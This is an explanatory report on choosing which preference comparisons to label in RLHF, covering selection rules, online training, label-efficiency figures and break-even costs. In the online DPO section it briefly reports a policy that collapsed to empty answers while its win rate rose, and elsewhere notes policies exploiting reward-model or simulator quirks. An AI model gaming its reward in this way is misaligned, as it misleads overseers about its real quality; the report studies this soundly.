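When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the least learnable half of the pool, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. But they identified those questions by training on the whole labelled pool, which a developer can't do before buying the labels.

Comparisons can probably be unlearnable in the same way. If the winner depends on a legal fact that the reward model's backbone doesn't represent, the heads may still disagree after hundreds of labels on similar pairs. A developer who pays experts $334 per comparison has good reason to check whether the reward model is improving on the subjects the rule keeps selecting.

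Selection also helps little when all the candidates are about equally useful. In one of Karamcheti and colleagues' datasets, doubling the labels from 200,000 to 400,000 raised accuracy by only 2%, so it hardly mattered which ones were labeled first. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar explanation for its own null result, in a setting where the policy generates new answers during training.

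*ActiveUltraFeedback* shows that the gain from DRTS depends on which models wrote the answers. With all 30 models, DRTS improved the policy by 0.112. With only the 15 largest, the gain fell to 0.017, less than random pairs had achieved with the full pool. The gain was 0.073 with the 15 smallest models and 0.090 with a mixture of the five largest and five smallest. Strong models write answers of similar quality, so a rule that selects pairs with large quality gaps has few to choose from. Adding weak models is cheap compared with buying labels. Generating all 30 answers to every prompt took about 600 GPU hours, or $1,800 at $3 an hour, about the price of 120 comparisons by the general annotator in the earlier table.

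### Uncertainty, diversity or quality gaps

Infomax and plain BALD are the most direct tests of choosing labels by uncertainty alone. Neither reliably beat random choice on prompts like those in the pool, though BALD's gain on news summaries is the main exception.

Uncertainty did help when combined with diversity. BAL-PM learned more slowly when Melo and colleagues removed either the uncertainty term or the diversity term. Replacing BALD's estimate with plain predictive entropy also made it much worse, which suggests that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helped. The diversity term had more influence on the early batches, and the uncertainty term gained influence later, once the ensemble had been trained on enough labels for its disagreement to be informative.

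The film-review result is about diversity, although Das and colleagues describe their rule as measuring uncertainty. Their experimental version omits p(1 − p) and uses fixed embeddings, so the annotators' answers never affect its choices. D-optimal design combines diversity with a preference for even pairs. The entropy rule has the same preference but did worse, so diversity was probably essential.

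DRTS and DeltaUCB succeed mostly because they pick pairs of answers that differ widely in quality. Taking the best and worst of the 30 answers, with no uncertainty estimate, worked about as well, but the judge had to score all 30. The two rules avoided this by relying on a Skywork model already trained on other people's preference data. The experiments used weights of 1 and 2 on the uncertainty estimate but not 0, so pairing the answers Skywork scored highest and lowest might have worked just as well.

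## Results when responses are generated during collection

In the fixed-pool experiments, all the answers existed before labelling began. A developer can also have the policy write new answers as the labels come in, which researchers call online training. As the policy improves, annotators compare the kind of answer it writes now, which is also the kind the reward model has to score next. The Pong agent that never learned to score points had no labels for its later play, because they all came from the start of training.

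A selection rule is also no longer limited to existing pairs. Suppose the policy answers a tax question twice and writes nearly the same thing both times. A label on that pair is worth little. If the policy writes another fourteen answers, one of them may contradict the rest, and a label comparing it with one of the others would be worth paying for.

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) have the starting model write many answers to each prompt, then choose all the pairs to compare before any labels arrive. This suits vendors who deliver labels in batches. Their method belongs to the same family as D-optimal design, but it aims for the best final policy rather than the most accurate reward model. In tests with film reviews and Anthropic's conversations, it consistently needed fewer labels than common selection rules. But because all the answers come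 from the starting model, they become out of date as the policy changes.

In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang (2026) trains the policy with a bonus for kinds of answer that past labels cover poorly, so the policy itself learns to write answers worth labelling. Zhang reports that this method consistently beat strong baselines.

### Sixteen answers for every label

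Asghari and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, reported a much larger saving in March 2026. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had learned from example answers but not yet from comparisons. They had 200,000 training prompts, on subjects from creative writing to science, and each prompt received one label. A round of training went like this:

1. The policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts. To keep the answers varied, it draws each token (a word or part of a word) from the five most likely ones.
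2. The reward model's 100 heads predict the outcome of every possible pair, and the pair on which their predictions vary most goes to the labeller.
3. The reward model trains on the 64 new labels.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's predictions for the labelled pairs, and for pairs that match the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. It then trains on another 64 prompts that nobody labels, again matching high scorers with low scorers.

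In the fourth step, the reward model's predicted preference determines how hard training pushes the policy towards an answer. If the reward model gives answer A a 73% chance of beating answer B, the signal is 0.73 − 0.5 = +0.23 for A and −0.23 for B. Earlier online methods that used such signals improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a nudge of 0.02, the two signals would be +0.25 and −0.21. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also prevented the collapse, but gave worse results.

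This method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, so its label efficiency factor was more than 10. The win rate is the average chance that the labeller prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting model's, measured on 1,000 new prompts.

A reward model, rather than people, labelled the responses in this experiment. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google had trained it on human feedback. It turned its scores for two responses into a Bradley-Terry probability and drew the label at random with that probability, so the labels were noisy, as human labels are. It was also much larger than the policy, so its preferences were not trivial to learn. But human noise may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, as this model's noise did by design.

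The same simulator determined the win rate, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's quirks would also have scored well. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the paper in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, considers the experiment solid evidence about this simulator and weaker evidence about real annotators.

### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

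Asghari and colleagues compared four methods, tuning each separately. Offline training differs from the best-performing method in several ways, so the factor of 10 does not measure how much uncertainty-guided selection alone saves.

| Method | Who writes the answers | How the pair is chosen | When the models train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | At random | Once, after all the labels |
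| Periodic | Latest policy, renewed every 25,600 labels | At random | From scratch every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Two of sixteen at random | After every 64 labels |
| Uncertainty-guided | Current policy | Highest variance among sixteen answers | After every 64 labels |

Only the comparison between the last two rows isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen. The reward models also had slightly different heads, but the more complex head did not help the other methods. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the uncertainty-guided method did best. According to The Weekly Salt's reading of the curves, periodic and plain online training helped but did not match the uncertainty-guided method.

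Asghari and colleagues plot the online curve but don't state how many labels plain online training needed to reach the same win rate. The number must lie between the 20,000 that were enough for the uncertainty-guided method and the 200,000 or more that offline training needed. The savings multiply, so if plain online training needed 60,000 labels, online updating would account for a factor of 3.3 and the choice of pairs for a factor of 3. Uncertainty therefore contributed a factor somewhere between 1 and about 10, though the extremes are unlikely because Asghari and colleagues write that online updating and the choice of pairs both brought "enormous gains".

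The periodic method is the closest to how developers buy labels, but 20,000 labels are too few to judge it fairly. Its first 25,600 labels all concern the starting model's answers, so at 20,000 it has had no chance to outperform offline training. A developer who retrains after each weekly batch of 7,400 pairs would probably get some of the benefit of online training sooner. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter periods work better, but each period requires training new models.

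In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Among the sixteen answers, the pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label choosing between them would be arbitrary. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", which disagree. Random selection will sometimes lead to money being spent on labels for pairs like the first. Part of the gain may therefore come from avoiding near-duplicates, which a rule that compares the wording could also do with much less computation. None of the four methods tests this.

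The second step uses infomax, which did poorly in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. It probably did better here because all sixteen answers come from one improving policy, so there are no weak, erratic models for it to favour. Asghari and colleagues' policy also learns from the reward model's scores rather than directly from the labels, so a pair can help the reward model without being a good example for the policy.

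### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would match a billion offline labels with a million of its own, a factor of 1,000. They fitted this formula to the offline and uncertainty-guided curves:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^−b

Here w is the win rate after n labels, and a is the number of labels at which the fitted curve passes 50%. The exponent b sets how fast the share of comparisons the policy loses falls as n grows. If b = 0.3, ten times as many labels would halve that share.

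The ratio between the two methods' exponents, b, matters more than the individual values of a and b. If 20,000 labels with the uncertainty-guided method match 200,000 with offline training, and a million match a billion, then b must be about 2.2 times as large for the uncertainty-guided method. The table gives the points in between.

| Uncertainty-guided labels | Offline labels for the same win rate | Label efficiency factor |
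|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 6.6 million | 66 |
| 200,000 | 30 million | 150 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |

Only the first row is a measurement; the others are extrapolated from the fit. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so a million labels is five times as many as it could supply, and a billion is 5,000 times as many. Small errors in the fit grow quickly when it is extrapolated this far. If the ratio of the exponents were 1.8 instead of 2.2, the factor at a million labels would be about 230, and if it were 1.5, about 70.

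The formula also assumes that every method's win rate approaches 100% as labels are added. In the same team's earlier experiments, all the curves seemed to level off, which the team attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. Offline training will start to catch up if the uncertainty-guided curve levels off first. But if the offline curve does, no number of labels will be enough for it to catch up, and the factor becomes infinite.

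At the general annotator's price of $15 per usable comparison, a billion labels would cost about $15 billion. Nobody would spend that much, so the projection is better read as a claim about how good a policy could be trained with a million labels, rather than as a cost saving.

### The 2024 forerunner

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* reports the earlier experiments, in which Dwaracherla and colleagues trained the reward model but not the policy. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two for comparison. The labeller was again a simulator, based on the larger Gemini Pro. To test the reward model, they had it choose the best of 100 new answers from Gemini Nano, then measured how often the simulator preferred that choice to an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

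The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which compares answers that each have some chance of being the best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the level that random pairs reached with 30,000. The policy never changed, so none of this reduction came from using answers from an updated policy. Part of it came from favouring good answers, which a developer can do without estimating uncertainty, so Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested a rule that drew answers with high predicted rewards more often. This was the best rule without uncertainty estimates, but double Thompson sampling clearly beat it over five runs.

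One prompt illustrates the difference. The simulator preferred answer A to answer B 57.5% of the time. The reward model trained with double Thompson sampling wrongly favoured B for a while, but its range of plausible predictions for A always extended above 50%, and it eventually came to favour A. The reward model trained without uncertainty estimates still favoured B after 40,000 labels. A single prompt is weak evidence, but it shows how an uncertainty estimate can help a model recover from a mistake if the range is wide enough to include the right answer.

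Infomax led in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, perhaps because it used labels to compare poor answers. This should be less of a problem when the policy is also being trained, because the policy gradually stops producing poor answers. That could explain why the team got good results with infomax two years later, though the 2026 paper doesn't compare the two methods.

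### A null result with online DPO

Oh and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month after the DeepMind paper. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026) compares random and active selection in online DPO, where the policy generates new answers throughout training but no separate reward model is trained on the labels. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, used several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as labellers, and repeated each run three times.

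Active selection gave no consistent gain. With GPT-5 as both labeller and judge, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs, but 49.0% after training on actively selected ones. Random pairs also led by 6.5 and 4.3 percentage points with the two smaller versions of GPT-5. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without, because active selection has to generate and score more candidates.

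Active selection seemed to protect fragile models from collapse. In one run with a safety reward model as the labeller, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote shorter and shorter answers, until all sixteen sampled answers were empty. Its win rate still rose above 70%, because the labeller scored empty answers higher than the starting model's answers. Oh and colleagues caught such failures by also testing the models on seven standard benchmarks.

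On harmlessness prompts, random selection led to average losses of 9 to 13 percentage points on these benchmarks in three of the twelve combinations of model and labeller. Active selection led to no average loss that large, but its apparent protection depends on a handful of failed runs. For the Gemma model with the safety labeller, the mean loss was 9.55 points and the standard deviation 15.90, roughly what you would get if two runs lost nothing and the third lost 28 points. The protection also didn't appear on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, where random and active selection each had three combinations with average losses above 9 points.

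The affirmative nudge is probably a cheaper way to prevent collapses than changing which pairs to label. It requires no extra labels and almost no computing, although Asghari and colleagues tested it in a different training method.

### Why the two results differ

The simplest reason the results seem to conflict is that the headline numbers come from different comparisons. Asghari and colleagues' factor of 10 compares uncertainty-guided online training with random offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues compare two kinds of online training. Even if selection had added nothing, online updating could have produced a large gain over offline training. Oh and colleagues' result contradicts only the unstated gap between Asghari and colleagues' two online curves.

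The selection rules also have little in common. Oh and colleagues' rule first picks the prompts for which the policy's answers have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy spreads its probability over many possible answers. It then picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Neither step measures disagreement among reward models. A request for a short story has high entropy because a story can go in many directions, even if the reward model already predicts annotators' preferences well. A large predicted difference means that the model is confident about the winner, so most labels will confirm its prediction. Infomax might reject the same pair because all 100 heads agree on it. The null result is thus evidence against one rule, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't test selection by maximum disagreement.

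Asghari and colleagues' training method may also make better use of each label. Their reward model learns from every comparison and can then score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. In online DPO without a reward model, each comparison only updates the policy. Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, and their best attempt was only somewhat better than offline training. If a method gets little from each label, choosing better labels may not help much.

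Another explanation, from Oh and colleagues, is that a modern language model has already learned so much in pretraining that it needs only a small adjustment, which almost any pair of its own answers can provide. Their training sets had only 10,000 examples each, drawn from two well-known datasets, while Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 prompts, which were also more varied and left more to learn. Model size seems a weaker explanation, since the models were close in size, at 7 billion and 9 billion parameters. Neither paper tests a model with 70 billion parameters or more, and Oh and colleagues leave open what would happen at that size.

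### Disagreement as a way to choose prompts

A later experiment is a useful check on these explanations because it combines online DPO and small models with a rule based on disagreement. In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), the policy generates 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best one. Prompts on which the votes are widely spread go to the labeller. The ensemble labels the rest, which adds no labelling cost. Only the policy trains on the ensemble's labels, because the reward models would otherwise be trained on their own predictions.

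For each prompt sent to the labeller, the method pairs the answer that one randomly chosen member scores highest with the answer that produces the most disagreement. It also drops pairs for which the members' individual predictions are too close to 50%. In the earlier example with five predictions, this filter would reject pair A, where every member predicts 50%, and keep pair B, where the predictions range from 10% to 90%.

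The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge not used in training compares answers. The number of labels is in brackets. SEA, from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), also uses an ensemble to choose pairs but doesn't concentrate labels on particular prompts.

| Policy | Before training | Online DPO, random pairs | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
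| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, AERO reached 40.6 with 6,600 labels, about a sixth of what online DPO used for the same score, but that model had only one training run. For the smallest model, Singhal and colleagues don't claim a clear winner among the active methods. The savings over online DPO come partly from the free labels, so they overstate what the choice of questions contributed.

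To isolate the effect of choosing prompts by disagreement, Singhal and colleagues sent the labeller the same proportion of prompts, chosen at random, and changed nothing else. Choosing by disagreement did better overall in all three paired runs on the smallest model. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen one time in eight, but the average was also higher at every label budget they compared. This is the cleanest test so far of whether disagreement helps in online DPO.

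In the DeepMind experiment, Asghari and colleagues chose prompts at random and used disagreement to choose the pair of responses, while this control kept the rule for choosing pairs fixed and varied only the prompts. The two experiments therefore support different uses of disagreement, and a developer could combine them. Asghari and colleagues list prompt selection as future work.

The labeller in AERO was again a reward model, but this one always labelled a given pair the same way. Noisy human labels would probably reduce the gain. The free labels carry the same risk as those in Ji and colleagues' method, because the policy will train on any mistake that the ensemble's members share.

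### Use in production

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues wrote that RLHF systems typically used whatever pair of answers the language model happened to write. Asghari and colleagues took their prompts from a collection that Google routinely uses to train its models, but they describe an experiment and don't say whether Google chooses labels this way for any released model.

Doing so with human annotators would require a different kind of contract. At 64 labels per round, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds, compared with the six that weekly deliveries allow. If each comparison takes six minutes, the labelling would take about 31 hours, plus training time between rounds, but only if the developer kept 64 annotators ready to work at the same time. Expert comparisons that take half an hour each would bring the labelling time to 157 hours.

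A popular chatbot could supply labels much faster, since some products already ask users to choose between two answers. Singhal and colleagues mention such systems but didn't study them. Users aren't paid to read carefully, and selecting the answers the reward model is least certain about would sometimes mean showing users bad ones.

A developer who keeps the weekly contract can still have the latest policy write the answers for each batch and choose among them by disagreement. Asghari and colleagues report results only for batches of 64, so it isn't known how much of their gain would remain with batches of 7,400.

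## Diminishing returns and the break-even point

The first thousand labels improve a reward model far more than the fiftieth thousand. A selection rule that cuts the number of labels needed by a third can save a lot of money, but a developer who spends the savings on more labels will see only a small improvement. The savings shrink if people take longer to judge the selected comparisons.

### A power law for labels

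Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model's error falls in proportion to N^−0.2, where N is the number of labels. Doubling the labels cuts the error by about 13% (2^−0.2 ≈ 0.87), and halving the error takes 2^5 = 32 times as many labels. At $5 a label, a developer who has bought 10,000 labels for $50,000 would have to spend a total of $1.6 million to halve the error and $51 million to halve it again. The 100,000th label reduces the error by about a sixteenth as much as the 10,000th.

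More labels can reduce only the avoidable part of the error. If a reward model predicts the wrong winner 35% of the time, and disagreement among annotators accounts for 25 points of that, doubling the labels shrinks the other 10 points to 8.7 and raises accuracy from 65% to 66.3%.

For the same number of labels, a label efficiency factor of 1.5 cuts the avoidable error by about 8%, and a factor of 10 cuts it by 37%.

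### Published curves

An early curve for human comparisons comes from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted this formula to reward models trained on comparisons of helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural (the paper doesn't give the base), doubling the comparisons adds about one percentage point. Getting the same gain from a bigger model would take about 4.4 times as many parameters. The fit is rough, and scaling was less predictable once the training data included attempts to provoke harmful answers.

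More data improves the reward model more steadily than it improves the policy. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on solutions to up to 11,000 maths questions and found steady gains from more data. For a training set of a given size, using more questions helped more than using more solutions per question. Over a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the policy's reward kept rising, but its scores on most reasoning benchmarks levelled off early. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts.

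The shape of the curve also depends on what the labels are supposed to teach. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided paying for labels by turning votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, into 15 million comparisons. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell as a power law. On questions with a correct answer, this happened mainly in the larger models. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no clear improvement at any model size. This may be because the models became more neutral about style with more data, while some of the test judges favoured a particular style, such as longer answers. A developer who wants to capture annotators' tastes therefore can't rely on a curve measured on factual errors.

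Free votes can still replace some paid labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues later fine-tuned these models on 7,000 to 800,000 human comparisons, and the earlier training on votes helped most when comparisons were scarce.

Adding poor data can fail to improve a reward model at all. In an ablation for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while adding curated pairs kept helping. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Improvement can also level off sooner when the learning task is simpler. *CDRRM* (2026) trained an AI judge that receives a rubric along with the answers. The judge stopped improving after about 3,000 examples, although the experiment continued to 20,000.

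The most detailed recent curve is in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each one pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. A much larger reward model labeled the comparisons and scored the chosen answers. The highest score each model achieved grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results are only weak evidence for one over the other.

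Aouad and colleagues explain this slow growth with a simple theory that treats the quality of each answer as a random draw from a bell curve. The best of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so a hundred times as many draws raises the gain by only about half. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, which limits how good an answer the labels can help find. The number of labels also limits how far a developer should train the policy away from its starting model. The safe distance grows only with the logarithm of M, and beyond it the policy may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

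By the paper's formula, the first doubling, from 600 labels to 1,200, brings 13% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels. The last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000, brings 10%. At $5 a label, the first costs $3,000 and the last $750,000. At 50,000 labels, a label efficiency factor of 1.5 would add 6% of the total improvement. The proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs without any information about the rewards, so a selection rule that updates after each batch might bring more improvement from the same number of labels. The paper leaves that question, and tests with human labels, to future work.

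### Small, middling and large budgets

The size of the budget also affects which labels are worth buying. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue that a developer should buy labels for typical examples when the budget is small and for uncertain ones when it is large. Their method for small budgets sorts unlabelled images into clusters and labels the most typical image in each. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, together with a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. With ten labels, they reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over ten randomly chosen labels.

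Their theory divides the cases into an easy region and a hard one. In one example, the easy region contains 80% of the cases, its error falls as e^−m after m units of labels there, and a label in the hard region has a tenth of the effect. At the start, an extra label removes 40 times as much error in the easy region as in the hard one (0.8 against 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). But the easy region soon has little error left. If the developer has been sampling uniformly, the next label removes more error in the hard region after about 4.7 units of labels in total.

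The same test gives a different result for a power law. If error is proportional to m^−0.2, an extra label in the easy region removes only about half as much error as one in the hard region, whatever the budget. A pure power law can't hold from the first label, because error would be infinite with no labels, so typical examples may still be the better purchase at first. But reward models start from a pretrained language model, and developers usually buy thousands of labels, so most contracts may be past the point where typical examples are best.

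The experiments on comparisons fit this only loosely. Melo and colleagues' method also moved from diversity towards uncertainty as labels accumulated, but this must be partly because early uncertainty estimates are poor. Poor estimates could also have contributed to Gleave and Irving's null result, since they stopped at 4,096 labels.

A developer can check which regime applies. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes a test that removes some of the existing labels, mostly from typical examples in one trial and atypical ones in another, and retrains the model each time. If removing the typical examples harms the model's performance more, the budget counts as low. The test takes extra computing time but needs no new labels.

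At the other extreme, if the budget is large enough to label every pair in a fixed pool, all selection rules produce the same dataset and the label efficiency factor is exactly 1. With a fixed pool, selection may therefore help most at medium-sized budgets, when the uncertainty estimates have become useful and many pairs remain unlabeled. A policy that keeps generating new answers never exhausts its pool, which is one reason the factor could keep growing with the budget, as it does in the curves that Asghari and colleagues fitted.

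### The break-even rule

A developer needs five numbers to decide whether selection saves money: the number of labels that uniform sampling would need (N), the average price of a label (c), the label efficiency factor (g), the price of a selected label relative to a random one (h), and the cost of running the selection (F). If h = 1.2, a selected label costs 20% more than a random one.

uniform sampling: cost = N × c

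selection: cost = (N / g) × h × c + F

Selection is cheaper when the difference between the two label bills exceeds F:

N × c × (1 − h/g) > F

Suppose N is 50,000, c is $5, g is 1.5 and h is 1.2. These inputs are illustrative, although 1.5 is close to the factor that Melo and colleagues measured on Reddit summaries. Uniform sampling costs $250,000. Selection needs 33,333 labels at $6 each, or $200,000, which leaves $50,000 to cover F. If g is only 1.1, selection needs 45,455 labels and costs about $273,000. Selection then loses money at any scale, and the loss grows with N, because h/g is above 1.

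The table gives the margin before F for other values of g and h, with N and c unchanged.

| Label efficiency factor (g) | h = 0.9 | h = 1.0 | h = 1.2 | h = 1.5 | h = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $45,000 | $23,000 | −$23,000 | −$91,000 | −$205,000 |
| 1.5 | $100,000 | $83,000 | $50,000 | $0 | −$83,000 |
| 3 | $175,000 | $167,000 | $150,000 | $125,000 | $83,000 |
| 10 | $228,000 | $225,000 | $220,000 | $213,000 | $200,000 |

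The price of a hard label hardly matters if selection cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of 10, but at a factor of 1.5 it determines whether selection saves money.

Most of F is probably staff time. Scoring a million pairs with 100 small heads before each of six batches would cost about $520, at the earlier estimate of $87 per batch. Writing the extra answers might cost about $1,800, as it did for *ActiveUltraFeedback*. If engineers also spend 300 hours at $100 an hour building and running the loop, F comes to about $32,000, and the net saving in the main example is $18,000. A second contract would need less engineering.

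In that example, selection saves $1 for every label that uniform sampling would have needed, so N must exceed about 32,000 to cover F. Selection breaks even much sooner when labels are expensive. At the expert's $334 per usable comparison, it saves $67 per comparison, and fewer than 500 comparisons would cover the same F.

Many developers have a fixed contract and care more about what they get for the money. If we ignore F, $250,000 of selected labels is as useful as g/h = 1.25 times the number of random labels the same money would buy. Under the power law above, the avoidable error is then 4% lower than it would be with random labels.

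### What a hard label costs

Time is only one part of h. Hard comparisons may also need more labels per pair, and the developer may discard more of them. Suppose annotators spend 20% longer on each selected pair, the developer buys 10% more labels per pair to settle disagreements, and 70% of the pairs survive quality checks instead of 80%. Then

h = 1.2 × 1.1 × (0.8 / 0.7) ≈ 1.51

Together, these three modest increases would cancel the benefit of a label efficiency factor of 1.5. A developer who collects one label per pair and keeps all the data avoids the last two increases but trains on noisier labels, which may lower g.

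Researchers have long known that labels differ in cost. In 2008, Settles, Craven and Friedland measured how long people took on real annotation tasks. They found that the times varied considerably between items in some tasks, and warned that a selection rule that ignores cost may do no better than random choice. The same year, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues showed in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* that the best method depended on how they measured cost.

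Evidence on comparisons between AI answers is newer and less direct. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately challenging question. The study had no set of easy questions for comparison, so it doesn't give a value for h.

Close calls are also less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgments of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. A developer who filtered training data the same way would discard many of the near-ties it had paid people to judge.

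Agreement can drop sharply when the task gets harder. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people compared answers to coding prompts, some of which included the detailed requirements of an imagined user. Annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time on the original prompts and 40% on the personalised ones, though both figures come from a few dozen judgments. Several annotators admitted skimming the longest answers and relying on rules of thumb. Skimming keeps the cost per label down but makes the labels less accurate.

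None of these experiments used a reward model's uncertainty to select the pairs, and a pair that is hard for a reward model may be easy for a person. In the earlier example about drinking water, the reward model's heads disagreed most about two answers with different verdicts, which a person can judge in seconds. They disagreed least about two answers that differed only in wording. A rule that measures epistemic uncertainty well might have an h close to 1, while a rule that favours predictions near 50% will collect more near-ties and probably have a higher h.

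Rules that select pairs with large gaps in quality may even push h below 1, because people decide quickly between an excellent answer and a poor one. At h = 0.9, even a label efficiency factor of 1.1 leaves a margin of $45,000.

A developer can also get more training data from a hard comparison once someone has read it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, 9% longer than those who just picked a winner. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, which gave an average of 10.4 training pairs per comparison instead of one. The extra pairs overlap heavily, so they can't be as useful as ten separate comparisons, but they require almost no extra reading.

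### The cost of waiting

With selection, each batch has to wait until the reward model has learned from the previous one. If checking, retraining and scoring take two days, the five gaps between six batches add up to ten days of delay. A team of four at $100 an hour each costs $3,200 a day, so ten idle days would cost $32,000, equal to F in the example.

The team would normally have other work to do in the meantime. The bigger cost may come from finishing the policy ten days late, and its size depends on the developer's plans. A developer can avoid the gaps by choosing each batch before the previous one comes back, but it then selects with an outdated reward model, which lowers g. Slow labelling also hinders research. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives long annotation intervals as one reason for testing the components of its method in only the first round.

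### Reusing labels for the next model

A developer will want to reuse its labels for the next reward model. Selected labels reflect where one particular model was uncertain, so they aren't the fair sample of the pool that random labels would give any later model. In 2019, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace tested whether data selected by one model was useful for training another, and found that it did not consistently outperform random data.

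This can turn a saving into a loss. In the main example, the developer saves $50,000 by buying 33,333 selected labels instead of 50,000 random ones. If each selected label is worth only one random label to the successor, the developer is 16,667 labels short of what uniform sampling would have provided. Buying those labels at $5 each costs about $83,000, which is more than the original saving.

The general condition is simple. Let g₂ be the number of random labels that each selected label is worth to the successor. The selected labels are worth N × g₂/g random ones, so the developer has to buy another N × (1 − g₂/g). Adding this to the cost of the selected labels, and leaving out F, selection is cheaper only if

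h/g + 1 − g₂/g < 1, which simplifies to g₂ > h

The original factor g drops out. If the successor needs as much data as the first model, selection pays only if the selected labels are still worth more to the new model than their extra price.

Some signs suggest that g₂ could be above 1. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used an existing reward model to select pairs and then trained new models on them, so its savings already include one change of model. Its best rules selected pairs with a gap in quality, which may depend less on what any one model hasn't learned. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a small model to select prompts for training a larger policy, which then did significantly better than its baseline, though this test didn't involve selecting human labels. Rules that spread labels across prompts probably produce more reusable data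 than rules based on one ensemble's disagreement.

All preference data, including random labels, also loses value as policies improve, because it compares answers that newer models no longer write. If the developer plans to replace most of its data anyway, reuse matters less and the original break-even rule is a better guide.

### What simulated labellers leave out

Most recent experiments on selection replaced people with an AI judge or a reward model. This makes it affordable to repeat an experiment with many rules and budgets, but it removes most of the costs described above. A simulated labeller needs no extra pay for a difficult pair, so h is 1 by design. It also answers immediately, so the 313 rounds of labelling in Asghari and colleagues' experiment required no waiting for annotators.

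The comparisons that are hard for simulated labellers may also differ from those that are hard for people. On the personalised coding prompts in *From Feelings to Metrics*, people agreed with each other 40% of the time, while the AI judges agreed with each other in all 30 judgments. An experiment that used those judges as labellers would have shown no drop in label quality on the harder prompts.

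Some simulations add noise to the labels, but usually as independent mistakes, which average out as labels accumulate. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random with Bradley-Terry odds, about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, and reward still grew in roughly the same way. Collecting more labels does not average out habits that annotators share, such as settling close calls by length.

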